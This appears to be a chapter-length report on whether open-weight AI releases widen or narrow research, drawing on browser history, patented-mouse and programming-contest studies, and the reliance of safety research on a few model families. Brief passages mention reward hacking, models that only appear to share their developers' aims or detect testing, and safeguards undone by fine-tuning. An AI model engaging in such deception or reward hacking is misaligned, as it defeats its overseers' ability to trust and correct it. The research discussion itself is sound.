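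The history of open models is consistent with weak network effects. In 2023 and 2024, other developers usually built their models on Meta's Llama, and in December 2024 Meta counted more than 85,000 derivatives (models others had adapted from Llama). Alibaba counted more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models in April 2025. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that Lambert started, estimated that by August 2025 more than 40% of new language-model derivatives on Hugging Face used Qwen, while Llama's share had fallen to about 15%.

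These counts are imprecise because they include compressed copies of the same model and experiments that nobody uses. Meta and Alibaba also had reasons to publicise large numbers. Total derivatives favour older model families, because a derivative stays in the count after people stop using it. The share of new derivatives better shows what developers are choosing now.

Developers left Llama within about a year, so its tens of thousands of derivatives and the software written for it did not keep them there, as they should have if the market had tipped. It would also be misleading to say the market then tipped to Qwen, because more than half of new derivatives still used something else. With shares of 40% for Qwen and 15% for Llama, the effective number of model families is at most about 5.5, however many small families share the rest, which makes the market fairly concentrated but far from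 a single standard.

Different labs lead on other measures. Google's models received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks before Mozilla recorded DeepSeek's models overtaking them on 3 August 2026. Moonshot had the most capable open-weight model in early December. Qwen's lead may last longer among small models that developers customise. Interconnects describes the alternatives from Google, Microsoft and Ai2 as major steps down in quality, but also notes that important staff have left the Qwen team.

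Interconnects still expects the number of open-model families to shrink, because training a competitive model costs billions of dollars and few companies have a commercial reason to give one away. Users would then converge on a few models because only a few exist, and cheaper training could reverse this. A protocol adopted because others use it would be harder to displace, since a rival would need to attract users as well as money.

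### How browsers came to share an engine

Web browsers show what can happen when rivals adopt a leading company's open release and stop building their own versions. A browser engine is the software that turns a web page's code into what appears on screen. Website developers test their pages on the engines that most people use, so pages tend to work best in popular browsers. This network effect puts pressure on a company with a less popular engine, even if the engine is good.

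Google launched the Chrome browser in 2008 and published most of its code as an open-source project called Chromium. The investor Bill Gurley, quoted in Interconnects, argued in 2011 that Google wanted to protect its search business by making "any layer that lives between themselves and the consumer" free, and did not expect to profit from Chrome directly. Chromium at first used Apple's WebKit engine, but in 2013 Google split off its own version, called Blink.

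Opera announced in February 2013 that it would drop its own browser engine, Presto, and build on Chromium. Microsoft announced in December 2018 that it would do the same with its Edge browser. It had spent years developing Edge's engine, but many websites did not work properly in it, and Microsoft said the change would improve compatibility for users and reduce work for web developers. The new Edge came out in January 2020. Both companies kept making browsers, much as a lab can stop pretraining and continue to sell products.

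Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, objected on the day of Microsoft's announcement. Its chief executive, Chris Beard, wrote in *Goodbye, EdgeHTML* (2018) that the decision gave Google control of "even more of online life". He argued that if enough people use Chromium, developers can stop checking whether their sites work in anything else, as many did when Microsoft's Internet Explorer dominated the web in the early 2000s. Firefox would then lose users for reasons unrelated to its quality. Mozilla had an obvious interest as a competitor, but the same mechanism had just made Microsoft give up its own engine.

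The browser market has not completely settled on one engine. Firefox still uses Mozilla's Gecko, and Apple's Safari uses WebKit. Apple long required other iPhone browsers to use WebKit too, so WebKit remains in use partly because Apple controls the iPhone.

Sharing an engine had mixed effects on security. Microsoft's engineers began finding and fixing flaws in Chromium, and every browser built on it could use the fixes. But a single flaw in Chromium can also expose all of those browsers at once.

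Microsoft also lost a defence built into its old engine. Browsers speed up web pages by compiling their code into machine instructions while the pages run, and attackers can exploit this step. From 2017, the old Edge compiled code in a separate process, so that Windows could forbid the process that displayed the page from creating new machine instructions. Chromium compiled code in the same process as the page, which made that rule impossible to apply. In 2021 Microsoft began testing a mode for the new Edge that restored the protection by turning the compiler off, which made the browser somewhat slower.

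The remaining independent browser engines still produce new methods. Mozilla sponsored the development of Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind browser attacks, and first shipped Rust code in Firefox in 2016. Chromium's developers reported in 2020 that about 70% of their serious security bugs were memory errors, and in 2023 they began allowing Rust libraries in Chromium. Ideas have also moved from Chrome to Firefox. Chrome began putting different websites in separate processes by default in 2018, to make it harder for a malicious page to read data from another site, and Firefox introduced a similar design in 2021. Google might have adopted Rust or something similar without Firefox, but by 2023 Mozilla had spent years testing the language in a widely used browser.

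## Does sharing a model widen or narrow research?

A free release can narrow research by leading rivals to abandon their own versions, as when Opera and Microsoft moved their browsers to Chromium and stopped developing their own engines. It can also widen research by bringing in people who could never have built the technology themselves and who may use it in ways its maker did not expect. Studies have found both effects. Academics who gained free access to patented laboratory mice took their research in more directions, while programmers who could see each other's code tried fewer ways of solving a problem. Much of the difference is probably because the mice were a research tool, whereas the code gave programmers working solutions.

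### Free access to patented mice

Biologists often learn what a gene does by altering it in mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice: Onco mice, which are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can switch off a gene in a single tissue. DuPont restricted academics' use of the mice and claimed rights over their later discoveries. In the late 1990s it signed two agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Academics got a free licence, DuPont gave up its claims on later discoveries, and the non-profit Jackson Laboratory distributed the mice.

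*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used these agreements to measure how openness affects research. Biologists who use an engineered mouse usually cite the paper that first described it. The study tracked citations to 2,171 such papers until 2006, including 130 that described mice covered by the agreements. Most of the others described "knock-out" mice, which were also patented. However, according to *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2010), the patent's owner never enforced it against academics' follow-on research. Murray and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare how citations to the two groups changed once the agreements had been in place for about two years.

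Citations to the newly opened mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase lasted, growing from 22% in the first three years after the adjustment period to 43% later. To find out whether the research had also become more varied, Murray and colleagues checked whether each citing paper's senior author, institutions, journal and subject keywords had appeared in earlier citations to the same mouse.

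| Change in citations to the opened mice | New to that mouse | Seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% (weakly significant) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |
| Keywords | +26% | −8% (not significant) |

New keywords are the most direct evidence of variety, because if biologists had only done more of the same work, familiar keywords would have become more common instead. New keywords normally become rarer as a paper ages, because later work covers similar ground. The American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* charts this decline for mice first described in 1992–94 and shows that new keywords became more common again for the Onco and Cre-lox mice when access improved.

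However, a keyword counts as new if it is new to that mouse, even if biologists have used it elsewhere for years. Some of the new lines of research may therefore have been existing projects whose leaders switched to a mouse that had become free. Switching would hardly have distorted the comparison, because there were so many other mice that they would have lost only about 1% of their citations even if every extra citation would otherwise have gone to them. But in that case openness would have moved research from some mice to others without adding to it.

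These percentages come from the working paper. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) again conclude that openness attracted new researchers and led to more diverse research. They also find that it did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, although a free mouse could have made creating another less worthwhile, as a free AI model does in the theory of preemption. Academics seldom depend on selling their mice, so this finding is only weak evidence about a company that depends on selling its models.

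The two agreements removed different obstacles. Biologists could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, but had to negotiate licences as their work moved towards applications. Cre-lox mice were hard to get. After the agreements, citations to Cre-lox mice rose by 120% in basic-research journals, with no change in applied journals. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57% in applied journals, with no significant change in basic ones. Better access to the mice led to more basic research, while fewer claims on the results led to more applied research. The exact size of the Cre-lox increase is uncertain because it is based on only 28 mice.

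Model licences can also separate these two obstacles. Anyone can download and study Kimi K3, for example, but its licence restricts larger companies that sell access to it. If the comparison with mice holds, K3's release should encourage basic research about as much as a fully permissive one would, and its licence should mainly hold back commercial work.

### Code that everyone can see

*"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports an experiment on the programming site TopCoder. Harvard Medical School wanted an algorithm that could label a large set of genetic sequences. The 733 people who signed up had two weeks to write one and could submit as many versions as they liked. An automated test scored each version for speed and accuracy.

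Boudreau and Lakhani randomly assigned the participants to three groups of similar skill. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended, although everyone could see the scores. In the open group, the whole group could see each version as soon as its author submitted it. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second. All three groups had the same total prize money, but in the open group half of it went to people whose code the winners credited.

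| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Versions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced the best algorithm with the least work. Its active members reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the closed group, though only 60% of participants answered that question. Of the 33 people who submitted code in the open group, 30 looked at other people's code, examining about 34 versions each. The gains went mainly to the stronger entrants. The cutoff for the top tenth was 94 in the open group and 47 in the closed one, while the median scores were almost the same.

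Three experts identified ten basic techniques and counted each combination as a separate approach. Based on Boudreau and Lakhani's figures for how concentrated the submissions were, the effective number of approaches (the measure introduced earlier for safety work) was about 10.1 in the closed group and 6.7 in the open one.

Part of that gap could exist because the open group submitted fewer versions. If its 99 versions had been a random draw from the closed group's mix of approaches, the effective number of approaches would have been about 9.3. The actual number was 6.7, which suggests that people also converged on what was already working. Every version in the open group used an approach that ranked in the top half by the best score anyone in the experiment achieved with it. Convergence saves effort when the early leading approaches are good ones, but it could lead people to miss the best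 approach if it performs badly at first and needs a lot of work.

There was only one group of each kind, so chance may have affected the results. This is less of a worry because the third group fell between the other two on the number of entrants, versions and approaches and on the best score. The smaller prize in the open group may also have put some people off, regardless of whether they could see each other's code. First place there paid $250 a week for the final algorithm, half as much as in the closed group.

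Sharing produced better solutions in Boudreau and Lakhani's study, but they warn that it will not always do so. They expect early sharing to involve the same trade-off more widely, making work easier to reuse but reducing effort and experimentation. They suggest sharing early when people already know which approach works best, and sharing only finished work when it is more useful to try many approaches.

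### Tools and solutions

A cheaper research tool makes more projects worth doing, and researchers with different interests can use it to study different questions. Suppose a project would be worth 10 to a biologist but would cost 6 to carry out, plus 8 to get the mouse she needs. She won't start it. If the mouse is free, the project is worth doing, and the same may be true for another biologist with a different question.

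The programmers were all working on the same problem, and scores showed whose solution was best. Most people who could see a version scoring 80 would spend a few hours improving it rather than start again with an untested approach that might score 20. Sharing code also made the contest less attractive to enter, because anyone with a good idea would have to share it with competitors immediately.

This distinction between tools and solutions is an interpretation, because neither study compared the two directly. The studies also differ in other ways that could explain some of the contrast:

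- **Who could take part.** DuPont's restrictions had kept some biologists away from the mice, so removing them could bring in new people. Every programmer could enter the closed contest, so opening it removed no barrier to entry.
- **When people shared.** The mice were finished products, while the programmers had to reveal unfinished work during a race.
- **What counted as variety.** Murray and colleagues counted the different uses of a mouse, while Boudreau and Lakhani counted different answers to one problem. Biologists could have asked more varied questions while more of them relied on the same few mice.

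A strong open-weight release should lead to more varied research with models but less varied ways of building them. Academics can use the weights to study questions such as how language models store facts. Rival labs already working on how to build a capable model can use the weights and the developer's technical report on training to copy or refine its approach instead of testing their own.

Whether an open model widens or narrows research depends on the user's goal rather than on whether they work at a university or a company. An academic who wants the top score on a popular benchmark is in the same position as the programmers, and may do best by adjusting whichever open model already leads. Harvey, by contrast, used K3 more like a tool. It accepted Moonshot's solution to the general problem of building a language model and worked on its own question of how to train a model on legal tasks.

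Even when a model serves as a tool, research can narrow in one respect. If hundreds of academics ask different questions about the same few open models, as safety researchers often do, their topics will be diverse but their evidence will come only from those models. By the mouse study's measure, this would count as an increase in variety.

### Why a middling answer can stop a search

If sharing a solution narrows research, the effect should depend on how good the solution is. People will ignore a poor one and have little reason to look further than an excellent one. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) examines the cases in between. The title refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

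In one numerical example of their theory, five people choose among five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of paying 0, a 10% chance of paying 6, and a 20% chance of paying 15. Several people can choose the same project and each receive the full amount. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects pay.

If nobody knows anything at the start, the five people spread out across all five projects. Each earns 3.6 on average in the first round. In the second, they all move to the best project they have found, which pays 11.0 on average, for a total of 14.6. They find a project that pays 15 about 67% of the time.

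Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project pays 6. Anyone who chooses it twice earns 12. Someone who tries an unknown project first earns 3.6 on average in that round and has a 20% chance of finding a project that pays 15. If they don't find one, they can choose the known project in the second round. That round is therefore worth 7.8 on average, for a total of 11.4. Each person therefore prefers the known project, so nobody finds one that pays 15, and everyone earns 12 instead of an average of 14.6. Although the information is accurate and the choices are sensible, the group does worse because no one explores on behalf of the others.

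Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the theory in an online experiment with 180 participants, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden in five mountains. In some rounds they learned at the start what one of the mountains contained. When that mountain held a gem of middling value, groups earned about 5% less than with no information. The share of unknown mountains they explored fell by 38.6 percentage points, and they were 56% less likely to find the most valuable gem. The information made no significant difference when the mountain held a poor gem, and earnings rose sharply when it held the best kind.

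The same pattern appears in research on the genetic causes of disease. Hoelzemann and colleagues compared thousands of diseases using a database that scores the evidence linking genes to each one. Diseases whose best candidate before 2000 was a moderately promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough later than diseases with only weak candidates. Finding a moderately promising gene delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years.

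One of the paper's examples is Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes extremely low levels of "good" cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, which then attracted much of the research. Scientists didn't identify the real cause, mutations in a different gene, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991.

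Diseases with promising early candidates might differ from others in ways that also make them harder to solve. Hoelzemann and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that scientists tend to start with genes that humans share with mice, because experiments on them are cheaper. Whether those genes matter for a given disease is largely luck, so the resulting differences in early evidence have little to do with how hard the disease is to solve. Estimates based on these differences pointed in the same direction.

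These results support the part of the interpretation about solutions, but only if the solution is good enough to use and not the best possible. Open-weight models often fit that description, since the main releases from LLaMA to Ergo were useful but trailed the best closed models. The experiment did not include anything like a tool, so the only evidence for the part about tools is still the evidence from the mice.

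### When competition pushes people apart

Unlike players in the basic game, rival labs lose money when they make the same choice. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore ran versions of the experiment in which a mountain paid nothing if too many people chose it. When up to three people could share a mountain, news of a middling gem no longer reduced earnings. It still cut exploration by about 20 percentage points and the chance of finding the best gem by 24.5 points, though the second result was only weakly significant. When only one person could profit from each mountain, the news had no significant effect. The pattern in genetics was also weaker in fields with more competition.

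Competition may not keep AI labs from converging on an open model. Labs that post-train the same free model equally well compete away their profits, so each has a reason to do something different. But the programmers also competed, for prizes that depended on rank, and they still converged.

The results may differ because the programmers could improve what they copied. A programmer could win by making the leading version slightly faster, but a player who chose a crowded mountain couldn't make its gem more valuable. Competition should therefore push labs towards different approaches when they can only resell a released model, but it may draw them towards the same model when a small improvement is enough to win customers.

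Whether sharing a model widens or narrows research probably depends on the market. If customers choose models by their rank on a shared coding benchmark, labs have a reason to refine whichever model leads it. If hospitals, law firms and game studios want different things, labs can earn more by developing their models in different directions, even if they all start with the same weights.

Since people explore less when others can use their discoveries, *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) tested in another experiment whether exclusive rights would lead them to explore more. Participants searched for first discoveries slightly more often when those discoveries were protected, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with protection, they searched 60% of the time when the goal was a first discovery and 72% of the time when it was a follow-up, although the theory predicted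 equal rates. People may prefer to build on existing discoveries for reasons that exclusive rights do not change. If the same is true of AI researchers, keeping models closed would do little to make them more original.

### What happened to research after LLaMA

The studies so far concern biologists, programmers and players of a game, but Habibi measured the effect of an open model on AI researchers. Habibi tracked weekly "contributions" on GitHub, where researchers store and share code, over 21 weeks around Meta's announcement of LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Contributions are mostly changes to code but also include reviews and discussions of problems.

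Habibi's treated group was about 6,400 people who had contributed to the code for papers on language models, excluding Meta employees. The comparison group was about 4,800 people who had contributed to large projects unrelated to AI. Other AI researchers would have been a poor comparison because language models were affecting their work too.

In the week after the announcement, the language-model researchers contributed less, perhaps because they were busy trying out LLaMA. Their contributions then rose for several weeks before levelling off. Compared with the other group, the increase was 40% to 140%, depending on the period and the statistical method. In one estimate, this was only about 0.8 extra contributions per person per week. The percentages are larger partly because Habibi measured each person's change against their own earlier average, so going from one contribution a week to three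 counts as much as going from 20 to 60.

The language-model researchers' activity was already growing faster than the other group's before LLaMA came out. This weakens the comparison, which assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without LLaMA. Habibi got similar results when allowing for a different linear trend in each group and when using a method that handles more complicated trends. Neither method can rule out a sudden acceleration for some other reason, and interest in language models was intense in early 2023.

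The most obvious alternative cause is GPT-4, which OpenAI launched on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. To rule it out, Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data that ended just before the launch. The increase was smaller but still significant, and the daily figures did not jump when GPT-4 appeared. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to explain the increase in the first few weeks, but it could explain some of the larger increase later, when researchers had access to both models.

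The choice of researchers may also have inflated the estimate. Habibi collected the list of papers in January 2024, so the sample could include people who joined language-model projects only after LLaMA's release. Their activity would have risen in 2023 almost by definition. Habibi acknowledges that the data do not show who used LLaMA, and says the evidence suggests a causal effect but does not establish one.

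Total contributions rose among both academics and people working in industry, but contributions of code to public projects rose clearly only among academics. The estimate for industry was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is roughly what one would expect if academics, who usually publish their work, used LLaMA as a tool and companies used it mainly in private projects. LLaMA's non-commercial licence also gave companies less reason to build on it publicly.

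Habibi's study measures how much people worked, so it cannot show whether their work became more varied. A hypothetical field publishes 100 papers a year, divided equally among four methods, so the effective number of methods is four. After an open release, it publishes 200 papers. The method best suited to the new model accounts for 140 of them, and each of the others accounts for 20. Those three methods each have five fewer papers than before, and the effective number has fallen to about 1.9. GitHub contributions would probably have doubled, just as they would have if the extra 100 papers had introduced ten new methods.

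A release like LLaMA could plausibly both open up new questions and lead researchers to answer an old question in the same way. Researchers could distinguish these effects using the designs of the earlier studies. To test for new questions, they could follow Murray and colleagues and check whether papers that use the released model come from new senior authors and cover new topics, compared with papers that use models whose availability did not change. To test whether methods have converged, they could follow Boudreau and Lakhani, classify the method in each paper, and calculate the effective number of methods before and after the release.

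## What does safety research look like when it depends on a few open models?

Academics, non-profits and small companies can examine and retrain only models with published weights, while staff at a closed lab can also work on their employer's own models. A release can therefore change what outside researchers study, and their findings can depend on which model they choose.

### Which safety work needs weights

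Much safety research needs only a model's answers. For example, a researcher can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users by sending it prompts through an API and scoring the replies.

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to find out how it produces its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety training and tests based on behaviour are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developer's aims, which is one reason to study its internals as well. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that commercial APIs do not give researchers the activations.

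| Safety work | Least access an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Testing a model's answers, or the security of agents built on it | An API |
| Trying new post-training methods | Weights, or an API that allows some fine-tuning |
| Reading or altering activations | Weights |
| Testing whether safeguards survive changes to the model | Usually weights |
| Tracing behaviour to training documents | Weights and training data |
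| Testing whether filtered pretraining data makes a model safer | Training data, code and enough computing power to pretrain |

Outsiders can do the work on training data with a fully open model such as Olmo 3, but not with Kimi K3 or R1.

Researchers also use open models where an API would be enough. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reviewed 274 papers on the security of AI agents. Nearly all of them used OpenAI's GPT models, but 137 (50%) used Llama and 78 (28.5%) used Qwen. A new open release could change which models these researchers test, but they could pursue most of their questions without it.

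### Small models from a few families

The best-known count of models used in interpretability research is now mainly of historical interest. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers from a survey of the field. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% still used models that scored below 40% on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing scores about 25%.

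Better open models existed by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggested that engineering was part of the problem. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over several machines. The group was also presenting its own remedy, NDIF, which keeps large models running on shared computers and lets researchers send experiments to them. This makes large models much easier to study, but only the ones NDIF hosts, so it could also concentrate research on those models.

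Newer counts cover far more papers but do not separate out safety research. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the models named in 74,029 papers on language processing, published from 2018 to June 2026. About 22,900 papers used an open-weight language model. Of those, two-thirds used a Meta model and 38% used one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The median size of the models used was 8 billion parameters, and K3 is 350 times larger. Size is only a rough guide to ability, so these figures cannot show whether the gap that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found has closed.

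*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found 157,446 papers across all scientific fields that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026, before K3 came out.

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
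| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Among papers that relied on a single open-weight family, half chose Qwen. Based on Dunivin's figures, the effective number of open families was at most about 3.4 in those papers and between 5.2 and 6.6 in papers that used several families. The share of papers using only one family fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in 2026, so comparison across families is becoming more common.

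Safety researchers may not follow the same pattern. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that much interpretability research uses small models and simplified tasks, and that many papers don't test whether their results hold for other architectures, but it gives no count of models.

### How a default model can mislead

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* how much a result can depend on the model. They studied a common way of improving a model's reasoning, in which the model attempts maths problems and a program rewards correct answers. Then they replaced the correct rewards with poor ones. The table gives the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised for maths, on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems.

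| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong solution | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Answers in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers raised scores by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, about a quarter of its total gain. Poor rewards that worked on Qwen often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2. A researcher who had tested a useless reward only on Qwen could have reported a large improvement.

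Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit on how far any one training update can change the model. In training, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the updates make the better-rewarded ones more likely. The researchers show that the limit favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code that it never runs, and random rewards raised the share of answers containing such code from 65% to over 90%.

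The habit of answering with code may not explain the whole gain. Suppose accuracy stayed the same within each style of answer. Even if the share of answers with code rose from 65% to 100%, that would add 21.4 points only if accuracy were 61 percentage points higher for answers with code than for the rest.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama 3.1 8B. It proposes that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when researchers gave the models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama for 3.8%. The gains from poor rewards also largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025, a newer contest.

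A third explanation is that strong models from any family benefit from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) partly supports this. It gave a version of OLMo 2 meaningless strings of text instead of maths problems and rewarded it at random. The results depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen and Llama. Random rewards can apparently bring out an ability that a model already has, so the distortion isn't unique to Qwen.

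These experiments concern maths, so applying them to safety is an inference. If a new training method raised Qwen's score on an honesty test by 20 points, but the same training with random rewards raised it by 15, only 5 points would come from what the method was meant to teach. Researchers can check for this by running the training with random rewards and by testing other model families, as Shao and colleagues recommend.

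Some differences between model families directly concern safety. One is how readily a model learns reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning to do this even after researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. How serious reward hacking seems might therefore depend on which family a researcher studies. *Breaking Bad* (2026), which audited models by intervening in their internal activity, also found sharp differences in how easily model families could be steered.

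Adding more model families and averaging the results does not fully solve this. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) warns that the average can be more precise but still describe individual families poorly. If a method improves honesty by 20 points in one family and reduces it by 10 in another, its average benefit is 5 points, which does not describe its effect on either family.

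### Which findings carry over

Some interpretability tools work across model families. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity in one model, including one linked to refusing requests, and looked for their counterparts in another. To do this, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They tested 110 pairs of models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

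How well a tool transferred depended on the prompts used to fit the map. Armstrong and colleagues developed a score for how well the prompts covered the relevant material, and it correlated with transfer success across more than 16,000 runs. This could make it much easier to check whether a finding from Qwen holds in Llama. But fitting the map requires activations from both models, so outsiders cannot use this method to check a closed model.

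The fact that a tool can be transferred between models also doesn't show that a conclusion about one model holds for others. The map adapts the tool to the second model, but nothing similar adjusts a claim that some kind of training makes models more honest. The experiments with random rewards show how badly such claims about training can fail on other models.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) quotes a 2020 argument by Chris Olah and colleagues that if findings did not carry over from one model to another at all, the field would need to focus on a handful of important models. Those would presumably be the models that matter most to the public, which may not include a small open model that is convenient to study.

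### How ready-made tools affect the choice

A developer can make its model more attractive to researchers by releasing tools for studying it. Google did this in 2024 with Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often much easier for researchers to interpret than the raw activations. One feature might respond to legal language, for example.

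*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) shows how much work such a release can save. The study examined how safety behaviour and language are connected inside three models. For Gemma 2, it used the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which covered all 42 layers. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers trained one autoencoder per layer themselves, 60 in total. A group with less computing power might have studied only Gemma.

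Similar tools exist for some other models. Researchers at Fudan University published Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B in 2024, and Google extended its own collection to Gemma 3 in December 2025.

Every tool or published result for a model makes it more useful to the next researcher. Network effects like this can concentrate a market on one product, but so far this one looks moderate. Llama's share of papers using several model families fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026, even though researchers had built a great deal around it. Gemma appeared in only 14.6% of those papers in 2026, though its share of interpretability research could be much higher.

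### Problems that open models add to the agenda

Open weights have also given safety researchers new problems to work on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 such problems in five areas.

| Area | Problems | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Can developers keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place? |
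| Resistance to tampering | 3 | Can safeguards survive when users modify the model? |
| Tests after modification | 4 | How dangerous could a modified model become? |
| Staged release | 3 | Can a developer widen access gradually before publishing the weights? |
| Origins and tracking | 3 | Which model is this, and what has happened to it since its release? |

Closed models raise some of these questions too, but their developers can also screen requests, block users or withdraw a faulty version. Anyone running an open model can switch off external safeguards, so the protection has to be in the weights.

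Filtering the training data currently looks like the most durable approach. It works better for removing whole areas of technical knowledge than for changing general tendencies such as rudeness. One filtering system that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Attempts to remove knowledge after pretraining have done worse, and independent testers have repeatedly undone them with modest further training.

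Developers publish little about most of these areas. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for popular open-weight models from ten developers. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI reported deliberately modifying its model, gpt-oss, to test for dangers, and none of the reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracking. The reports may omit work the developers did, and the comparison excludes the separate screening models that some of them publish. Still, outsiders who want to know how these models behave after modification usually have to test them themselves.

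Research on model origins has produced statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Applied widely, these tests could also help measure how varied the field is by showing how many apparently different models share the same pretraining, although testing every pair on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

The wider field's priorities in 2026 overlap only partly with this list. They also include testing models that can detect when they are being tested, verifying AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and containing agents. These problems affect closed models at least as much as open ones, and outsiders often cannot study them in the most capable systems. Open releases may therefore draw some researchers towards problems they have the access to solve. That makes the agenda more varied if these researchers are new to safety research, but the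 effect is less clear if they stop working on other safety problems.

### More researchers, the same few models

The strongest argument for open weights in safety research is that they let more people take part. Casper and colleagues credit R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Habibi's study of LLaMA found more activity among language-model researchers but did not count safety researchers separately, so it cannot show how many of them a release brings in.

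Open weights also let researchers repeat old experiments, because an archived copy of a model such as Llama 2 will still run after Meta stops supporting it. Closed models can be withdrawn. Dong and colleagues identified 20,575 papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these papers had used at least one version that its developer had since deprecated, and 34.3% had used one that was no longer available.

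When many groups study the same model, they can compare results directly and catch one another's mistakes. But repeating a study on that model cannot show whether the result depends on one of its quirks. Suppose 30% of model families have a quirk that makes a useless safety method appear to work. If ten groups test the method on one family, there is a 30% chance that all ten are misled. If one group tests it on three unrelated families, the chance that all three give misleading results is 0.3³, or 2.7%. In practice, model families are trained on much of the same web text, so their quirks are probably not independent and the true figure would be higher.

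One way to get both more researchers and more variety would be to release small, open versions of closed models. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Martian propose that governments require labs to do this. Within three months of deploying a frontier model, a lab would publish a version with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, trained on the same data and refined to imitate the original. Researchers could then study a small version of each lab's model instead of relying on Llama and Qwen.

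Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that a version with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. A version of one of the largest models would cost more, since the smallest allowed for a model the size of K3 would have 14 billion parameters.

The proposal works only if safety findings from small models hold for large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment, led by one of them, in which researchers planted a fault in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a correction for it. The correction also worked in a larger Qwen model and a Llama model, reducing how often the fault appeared from nearly 100% to below 5%. The largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about frontier systems. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that abilities grow smoothly with size, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite evidence that many appear only in the largest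 models. If dangerous behaviour also appears only in the largest models, researchers could miss it even if they studied every smaller version thoroughly.

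## Does a free release give rivals reason to spend less on safety?

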